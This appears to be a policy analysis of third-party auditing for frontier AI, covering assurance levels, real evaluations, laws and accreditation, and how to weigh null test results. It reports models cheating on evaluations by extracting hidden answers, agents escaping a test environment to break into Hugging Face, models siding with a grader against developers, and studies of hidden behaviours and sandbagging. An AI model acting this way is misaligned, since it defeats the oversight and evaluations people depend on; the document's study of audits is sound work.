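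AAL-3 auditors trust that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could still miss tampering with the chips or collusion between several parties. Brundage and colleagues think people should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high and they expect the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could use it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. They would also rely on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic proof of the software it is running. They might confirm, despite any attempts at evasion, that a company had obeyed agreed limits on fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities.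 They should be able to detect all cheating except methods that are entirely new or that exploit unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

### Which level, and at what cost

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. One possible definition of a leader is a company that has built a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Brundage and colleagues don't say which developers should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

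The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. Even the highest estimate would be a small expense for OpenAI or Google. For a small developer, $300,000 could be a serious burden, and the definition of frontier AI does not exempt small developers.

AAL-1 could also cost more than it first appears because each audit covers one system for a short time. A developer that released four major models a year and paid full price for each audit would spend $1.2 million to $2.4 million, more than the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. Repeat audits would probably be cheaper, since the auditor could reuse its tests, but a company that releases models often may still get better value from AAL-2.

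### When findings lapse

Under the proposal, an audit's findings are valid only while the conditions they depend on still hold. The auditor lists those conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of them changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the finding until someone has reviewed it. For example, a finding that a model can't help with novel cyberattacks might lapse when the company gives the model a web browser, because nobody has checked whether the browser makes the model more dangerous.

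Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so auditors would check them on different schedules. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously.

Deciding which changes are material is hard, and the field has no agreed answer. If every change counts, a service that changes every few weeks will rarely have a valid finding, but small changes can add up if only large ones count. Suppose a rise of five percentage points in a model's success rate on hacking tasks triggers a review. Ten updates that each add two points would raise the rate by 20 points without triggering one. Auditors could avoid this by comparing each update with the version they audited rather than with the previous version.

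Lapses will also be hardest to notice at AAL-1, where auditors don't monitor continuously and depend on the company to report changes. Most developers would start at AAL-1, so its reports should probably have a fixed expiry date as well.

### Real evaluations on the scale

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test case because most of its conditions were published (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model can complete 50% of the time.

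| Feature | What AAL-1 calls for | What METR had | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to several versions | The final model and a "railfree" version | Good |
| Extra outputs | Written reasoning and token probabilities | Written reasoning; no mention of token probabilities | Partial |
| Filters | The option to switch them off | Probably covered by the railfree version | Probably good |
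| Company information | Written statements, organisation chart, staff interviews | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and incident reports; no mention of interviews | Partial |
| Tests | Dangerous-capability tests and limited red-teaming | A suite of software tasks | Partial |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Not stated | Unknown |
| Independence | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Disclosure that OpenAI had to approve the published text | Good on disclosure |

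The evaluation fits AAL-1 for one type of risk, provided METR had at least a few weeks. It goes beyond AAL-1 in one respect, because it included information on past incidents, which Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-2. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

OpenAI's right to approve the text is the most serious weakness. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

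An AAL-1 label would also not have shown how badly the main measurement went. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left out the cheating attempts (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

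METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The levels are supposed to express confidence in a conclusion, but their descriptions mostly list what the auditor received and did, so an auditor can have everything AAL-1 calls for and still learn little from its main test.

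METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026 falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered the companies as well as their models, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the assessment window lasted only a month, from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

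The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is harder to assign to a level. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. But they did get evidence that outside evaluators rarely see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts resemble AAL-2 evidence, but the time and model access fall short of AAL-1.

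### One number or several?

Each level combines access, time, scope and independence, which don't always increase together. An auditor who spends three weeks testing several versions of a model for hacking ability alone could reasonably claim AAL-1, and so could one who spends three months examining four kinds of risk. The level descriptions also have no rule for mixed cases like the Hugging Face investigation.

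*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rival design with such a rule. The auditor rates each stage of an AI system's life cycle from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall one. A system with three stages rated 4 and one rated 2 gets an overall 2, so good work at one stage can't make up for a failure at another. But a system rated 2 at every stage gets the same overall score. The scale also combines two things that the AALs separate, how much access the auditor had and how good the work was. A 1 means that the auditor didn't get enough access to judge, while a 2 means that it got enough and found the work below the industry's baseline.

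Goyal and colleagues provide experimental evidence that auditors need different resources for different tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They tried three tasks:

- To estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, the auditors benefited more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access.
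- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another, they needed access to its internals, and the early layers helped most.
- To detect lies by four large language models, they gained a lot from a first look inside the model and little from seeing more layers.

For kinds of lies the auditors hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but more computing power did. Auditors could sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power, so they can negotiate for these when a company refuses to give them deeper access to its model.

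These were simulations, and two of the three tasks used small classifiers instead of frontier models. None of the tasks involved dangerous capabilities, so the results don't show what an auditor needs in order to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that an auditor with deeper access always learns more.

A single level would be easier to use than the obvious alternative, a profile with a separate score for each feature. Charnock and colleagues already separate model access, information and time within their Access Levels. A profile of the Hugging Face investigation could show good access to records, poor access to the model and very little time. But if one audit had better access and another lasted longer, a buyer couldn't rank them without knowing which matters more for the risk in question. Readers already struggle to interpret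 two levels of assurance, so many would probably ignore four or five separate scores.

The best compromise would be to print a headline level set by the weakest feature, with the profile directly beneath it. This would add little work for auditors, because Brundage and colleagues already want each report to state its scope, its exclusions and the reasons for them. A developer would also have less reason to give an auditor impressive access but only a week to use it.

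### Problems that a higher level may not solve

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks documents are a poor substitute for people. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. On this view, AAL-2 is a big improvement on AAL-1 because its auditors interview staff across the company. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few auditors could staff such a team, and it could easily cost more than Brundage and colleagues estimate.

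AAL-3 has the opposite problem, since auditors who spend years at a company may come to identify with it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan to place evaluators inside companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the company pay AAL-3 auditors and that an oversight body inspect their work. These rules would reduce the financial pressure on auditors but wouldn't prevent them from becoming friends with the company's staff.

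Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to assess models that can recognise when they are being tested. In the AAL scheme, auditors see some of the model's internals at AAL-2 and get full white-box access from AAL-3. An AAL-1 auditor would therefore have little basis for concluding that a model isn't hiding something.

Timing also matters, because Apollo Research expects some signs of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) to appear partway through training and disappear before release. MINT Research describes Apollo's tests on saved versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario, where the model had to break a promise to please an automated grader, a late version sided with the grader over its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. AAL-1 auditors may get several versions of a model,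 but they don't start to see training logs until AAL-2.

Finally, an auditor can confirm that staff followed every procedure without learning whether they understood the system they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that no earlier audit proposal, including the AALs, would check this. The gap will matter more as AI does more of the research, because staff may approve work that none of them did or could explain.

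### How the forecasts have held up

Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already reach AAL-1 in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

By early December 2026, no published audit appeared to state an AAL. Nobody certifies the levels, so an auditor could claim AAL-2 without anyone checking. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body that would accredit evaluators. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes AVERI as a think tank that would run some pilot audits. It doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

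In August 2026, AVERI took part in a pilot on protecting secrets during evaluations. Normally, either the evaluator has to show the developer its test questions or the developer has to hand over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both. Google and AVERI each put encrypted material into an enclave, a sealed part of a server whose contents neither could read. They had approved the enclave's code beforehand, and hardware attestation let them check that it was the code actually running. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

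The 2026 pilot was an advance on a similar trial in 2024, which used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But the pilot was not an AAL-2 audit. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was already a year old, and it fitted on a single chip. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify the attestation. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. MINT Research reports that the method added less than 5% to computing costs, and that the main expense was legal agreements and code review.

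The projects that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in the autumn come closer to AAL-2. But Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI and METR's work at Anthropic both concentrate on misalignment, and Apollo will probably not finish before March 2027. The forecast for AAL-2 concerned what auditors could do rather than what companies would allow, so it may have been right about the technology. But it was too optimistic by at least half a year about when the public would see an AAL-2 audit.

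AAL-3 looks very unlikely by early 2027. No company has let outsiders examine whatever those outsiders choose, and even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. No oversight body exists to receive unredacted reports. It is also unclear how the audits would be funded. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it took no payment for the Gemini pilot. This arrangement works for a pilot but not for years of continuous auditing at several companies. Brundage has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, much like the system that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

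## What depth do current laws and agreements require, and who would verify it?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an audit at a stated level of assurance. Illinois is the only US state that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, and that requirement starts in 2028. The EU sets the most demanding standard for testing but defines it as the "state of the art", which can be interpreted in different ways. The White House's voluntary accord sets the nearest deadline for outside auditing but gives the least detail.

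| Instrument | What developers have to do | Is a depth fixed? | Outside check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate models for systemic risks and report to the EU's AI Office | Only "state of the art", with 20 business days as a guide | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
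| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | None required | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | No | Independent audit of compliance | January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | No | Outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; first target dates 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

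### The EU's moving standard

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out these requirements in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act.

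The Code requires evaluators to guard against weak elicitation and models that deliberately underperform, and to match the effort a realistic attacker could manage. They must also have enough computing power and time, with 20 business days given as a guide for the time. OpenAI signed the Code, but SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra. This alone doesn't show whether OpenAI complied, because the 20 days are not a strict minimum.

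One advantage of a moving standard is that as evaluators improve, developers can't keep repeating tests that were adequate two years earlier. But developers can disagree about what the state of the art is, and the Code has no scale for settling this. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels provide a scale for access, but it is based only on their own reading of the Code.

Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it used its findings on Fable 5 to assess Opus 5. The second applies if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators could therefore reduce outside testing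 without any developer breaking the Code.

Most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories send it a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish at most a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If Mistral Large 3 counts as a model with systemic risk, the AI Office may know a good deal about how Mistral tested it, even though the Future of Life Institute found no published testing to grade.

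The Commission can also test a model itself, which the US state laws don't provide for. Under Article 92 of the act, it may do so if a developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access. On paper, this is the strongest check on depth that any of these authorities has, but its effectiveness will depend on whether the AI Office can recruit people who can run the tests.

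### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, imposes similar duties.

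Neither California's nor New York's law sets a minimum for the testing. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, and if it used no outside evaluators, it can comply by reporting that. A summary of either a short question set or a month of expert red-teaming could meet the requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the three state laws, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

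Without an audit, an employee who knows that a test was superficial may be the only person who can expose it. California protects such employees, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini says they can sue a developer that retaliates. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and send the employee who filed a report monthly updates on the investigation.

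### What the Illinois audit covers

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework much like California's, and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to start.

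The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify a level of assurance, such as limited assurance, reasonable assurance or an AAL. In US accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the rules for auditing financial statements, and an auditor who follows them aims for reasonable assurance. A court might therefore read the phrase as requiring reasonable assurance. But frontier AI has no equivalent standards, so an auditor could just as easily argue that the lighter work common today is the best practice available.

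A bigger problem than the missing level is what the auditor checks, which is whether the developer complied with one section of the act. That mostly means whether it wrote the required documents and followed its own framework. If a framework calls for a single multiple-choice test on biological weapons before each release, an auditor could establish beyond doubt that the developer ran the test every time and report full compliance. DO-178C has the same weakness when a program's requirements overlook a hazard.

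A determined auditor would have some grounds to go deeper. The same section of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor could argue that checking compliance with this ban requires repeating some of the developer's tests to see whether the published results are true. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. The act also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

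The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. That is more than most system cards reveal about outside testing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Readers could then compare the depth of two audits if the redactions leave the methods visible.

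State officials may see no more of the auditor's report than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and the act allows redactions even when officials ask for the report. They could therefore struggle to tell whether the developer has blacked out a serious audit finding as a trade secret.

The Illinois act requires some independence between developers and auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick another the next year. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic would rule a firm out. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with specialists in frontier safety, but the act creates no body to check this.

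A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The largest first penalty would be no more than the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine. The act does not penalize auditors for poor work.

It also doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its auditor in late 2028 might not publish anything until 2029, several generations of models from now.

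Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. This could help with comparison because researchers could collect the summaries automatically, as Reuel and colleagues do with benchmark results. But the format won't help much if summaries omit the number of attempts or the safeguards in use, and the act doesn't require developers to include either.

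### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

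The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of checking:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
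- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed.

Under the accord, the outside auditor examines the company's controls, which is different from finding out how dangerous a model is. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its hacking tests on schedule and passes the results to the right people without asking whether the tests were hard enough.

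On 3 December, the White House announced target dates for these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, they are also to announce a process for implementing the internal controls. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. SpaceX, xAI's owner, has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

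The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline yet for finishing an audit. The White House described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the accord's own wording. If the companies follow the broader description, auditors might test models as well as controls. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one set of standards for all six companies or a separate set for each. If each company had its own set, the audit results would be no easier to compare than today's system cards.

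Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the auditor deadline with evaluators they have already engaged, such as METR. The accord may have a larger effect on xAI, whose model card for Grok 4.1 didn't specify whether any outsider had tested the model.

### One commitment, very different audits

Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope, and publish a favourable conclusion that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

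Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, and the article discloses this. Its objection is still accurate about the accord's text. A National Law Review analysis that is more favourable to the accord lists the same omissions and adds that the companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

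But there is a reasonable case for leaving the methods open. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and a law that prescribed particular safeguards or tests could soon be out of date. For instance, a law that had named AISI's Zero Energy range as the standard test for hacking would already need amending, because two models have beaten that test. A duty to have effective controls and let independent people test them would probably last longer.

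But this is an argument against prescribing specific tests, and Desai mostly wants to prescribe other things: the assessors' qualifications, disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest, and independent review of their work. These requirements don't go out of date when a model beats a benchmark. Accountants already work this way under ISAE 3000. An accord that required independence, a stated level of assurance and a summary of the work would still fit on a page or two.

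The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord raises the possibility of later turning its steps into law. Who takes part in those meetings will matter, because smaller developers may find that their larger rivals wrote the standards. In August, the White House gathered the leading AI companies to discuss the rules for frontier models, and smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were being kept private (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders also can't hold a company to a standard they haven't seen.

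Congress could settle some of these questions, but its main proposals are not yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would no longer choose who checks their work.

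### Who would certify the auditors

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Anyone can offer it, and buyers can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. Several governments and research groups now want to change this, and their plans differ mainly in how much power they would give to whoever supervises the auditors.

California has gone furthest among the states. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes two California measures that work together. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

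Registration alone shows little about an auditor's skill, because the registry could be just a list of names and addresses. Whether it shows more depends on the standards from the working groups. California's rules could also have effects well outside the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a firm that audits them under the Illinois act may first have to register in California if AB 1405 treats that work as an AI audit.

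Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027. Licensing would be stronger than registration if the state tests applicants and can revoke licences.

The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) takes a gentler approach, treating assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and encourage people to adopt it. It relies on a voluntary code of ethics and a shared description of the skills auditors need, and leaves professional certification for later. This makes sense in a young field, since nobody can accredit a firm against standards that don't exist. But a voluntary code won't stop a developer from hiring an auditor who ignores it.

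In Europe, a think tank called interface wants the AI Office to oversee outside evaluators and run a clear accreditation scheme for them. It argues that developers would share sensitive information more readily with evaluators they trust. It also wants the EU and its member states to fund competitions and grants to ensure there are enough evaluators. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse in September that would also accredit evaluators.

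Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors. The best-known example of such a body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen as proof that auditors have their reputations at stake. The case also suggests that this doesn't always prevent bad audits, since Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in the business and still approved Enron's accounts. Investors found out that the accounts were unreliable only after they had lost their money, which is largely why Congress decided that auditors needed an inspector.

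| Arrangement | Payment and independence | Accreditation | Power to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer chooses and pays; the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | None | Fines for developers, none for auditors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups will write the standards | Registration | Unregistered auditors may not work |
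| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | A state licence, if legislators agree | Undecided |
| EU AI Act and Code | Usually the developer pays; evaluators must be independent | None, though interface proposes it | Fines for developers |
| White House accord | The company hires; the accord doesn't define "independent" | None | None |
| UK roadmap | The client pays; voluntary code of ethics | Professional certification, later | None in law |
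| US accounting overseer | The audited company pays its auditor, under detailed independence rules; a levy funds the overseer | Registration and regular inspections | Fines, suspension and loss of registration |

The arrangements in the table are weakest on payment. Even in US accounting, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. None of the arrangements has adopted the random assignment or the central payment pool of the Gujarat trial. An inspector with real powers might partly make up for this, because an auditor who pleases a client with a soft report could lose the right to audit any company. Of the AI schemes, only California's and possibly Virginia's could develop to include an inspector like that.

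Private standards may fill part of the gap sooner. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Retesting every quarter is a good way to keep findings from going out of date. But the offering isn't designed to establish whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.

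The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed accreditation system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behave. The Illinois audit could likewise fail to change how developers behave if auditors check only whether developers followed their own frameworks.

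The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A licence can confirm that an auditor is honest, independent and technically qualified, but not that a virology test predicts what a terrorist could do with the model. An accreditation body would have to be careful not to imply otherwise.

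Strict rules could also do harm by excluding capable evaluators. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and several of them are small non-profits that might struggle with the paperwork or with rules designed for accounting firms. If a licensing scheme shut them out, the remaining auditors could be better documented but worse at finding dangerous capabilities. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing what evaluators can find and keeping the administrative requirements light. They have little time, because Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, even if no one has set standards for those auditors by then.

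## How should a reader weigh two safety claims that rest on unequal checking?

Until there is a standard for how deeply developers must test their models, readers will have to compare safety claims that sound alike but rest on very different amounts of testing. A simple calculation shows how much two such claims can differ.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each report that their tests found no sign that their new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A gave its model a short set of questions, while B had specialists spend weeks testing a helpful-only version of its model.

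### What a null result leaves open

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a model has the dangerous ability. Let s be the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Assume for now that the test never gives a false alarm. A null result can then come about in two ways:

- The model has the ability and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − s).
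- The model doesn't have the ability, with probability 1 − p.

The chance that the model has the ability despite the null result is therefore:

remaining chance = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, is 20% for both models. If A's test has a sensitivity of 50%, the chance that its model is dangerous after the test finds nothing is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. If B's test has a sensitivity of 90%, that chance is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. A's model is more than four times as likely to be dangerous, even though both developers published the same sentence.

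The answer depends on p as well as s. If A's model is much weaker than B's, p might be only 5%, and a null result from A's light test would leave about a 2.6% chance that A's model is dangerous, roughly the same as B's thorough test leaves for B's model. But someone else's findings can raise p. Suppose B's tests had revealed the ability, and A's model does about as well as B's on public benchmarks. A reader might then raise p for A's model to 80%, and A's null result would leave a 67% chance that its model is dangerous.

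Real tests give false alarms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how often a method gets an alarming result from dangerous models with how often it gets one from acceptable models. If both rates are 90%, a failure to get an alarming result from a new model is no evidence of safety. A reader therefore needs to know a red team's false-alarm rate as well as its success rate on dangerous models.

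B's result may be better than A's but still not good enough to justify release. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, bases the acceptable risk on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release only if the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. If p starts at 20%, the evaluation needs a sensitivity of at least 96% to meet that standard.

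### When nobody knows how sensitive the test is

Developers almost never publish a figure for s, so readers have to estimate it from the description of the test. A wide range reflects the uncertainty of that estimate better than a single number does.

| Developer | Plausible sensitivity | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to 90% | 15% to 2.4% |
| B | 80% to 95% | 4.8% to 1.2% |

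The ranges for the remaining chance overlap between 2.4% and 4.8%, so a reader can't rank the two models with confidence. B is still the better guess, because the remaining chance is about 9% for A and 3% for B if the average sensitivity is the midpoint of each range.

The most direct way to measure s is to plant an ability or behaviour in a model and see how often the test finds it. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

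In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how often an AI investigator could identify hidden behaviours in models. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. The investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations.

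If p is 20%, those three success rates would leave remaining chances of about 14%, 9.5% and 3.2%. The sensitivity of one method can therefore vary almost as widely as the range for A, depending on how the problem got into the model, which nobody knows in advance for a real problem.

The AuditBench models also had planted behaviours rather than dangerous abilities, and planted cases can be unrealistic. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), an early study that hid abilities behind a password, warns that testers may find planted abilities easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones. Tests can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded trial of tests for deliberate underperformance in which the testers at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three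 harmless ones.

Estimating s precisely also requires many known cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that a tester with 100 known cases could measure a sensitivity near 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. The calculation is for software that scans test transcripts for violations, but the same statistics apply to other tests. If B built 100 models with planted abilities and its test caught 85 of them, the remaining chance would still range from about 1.6% to 5.5%.

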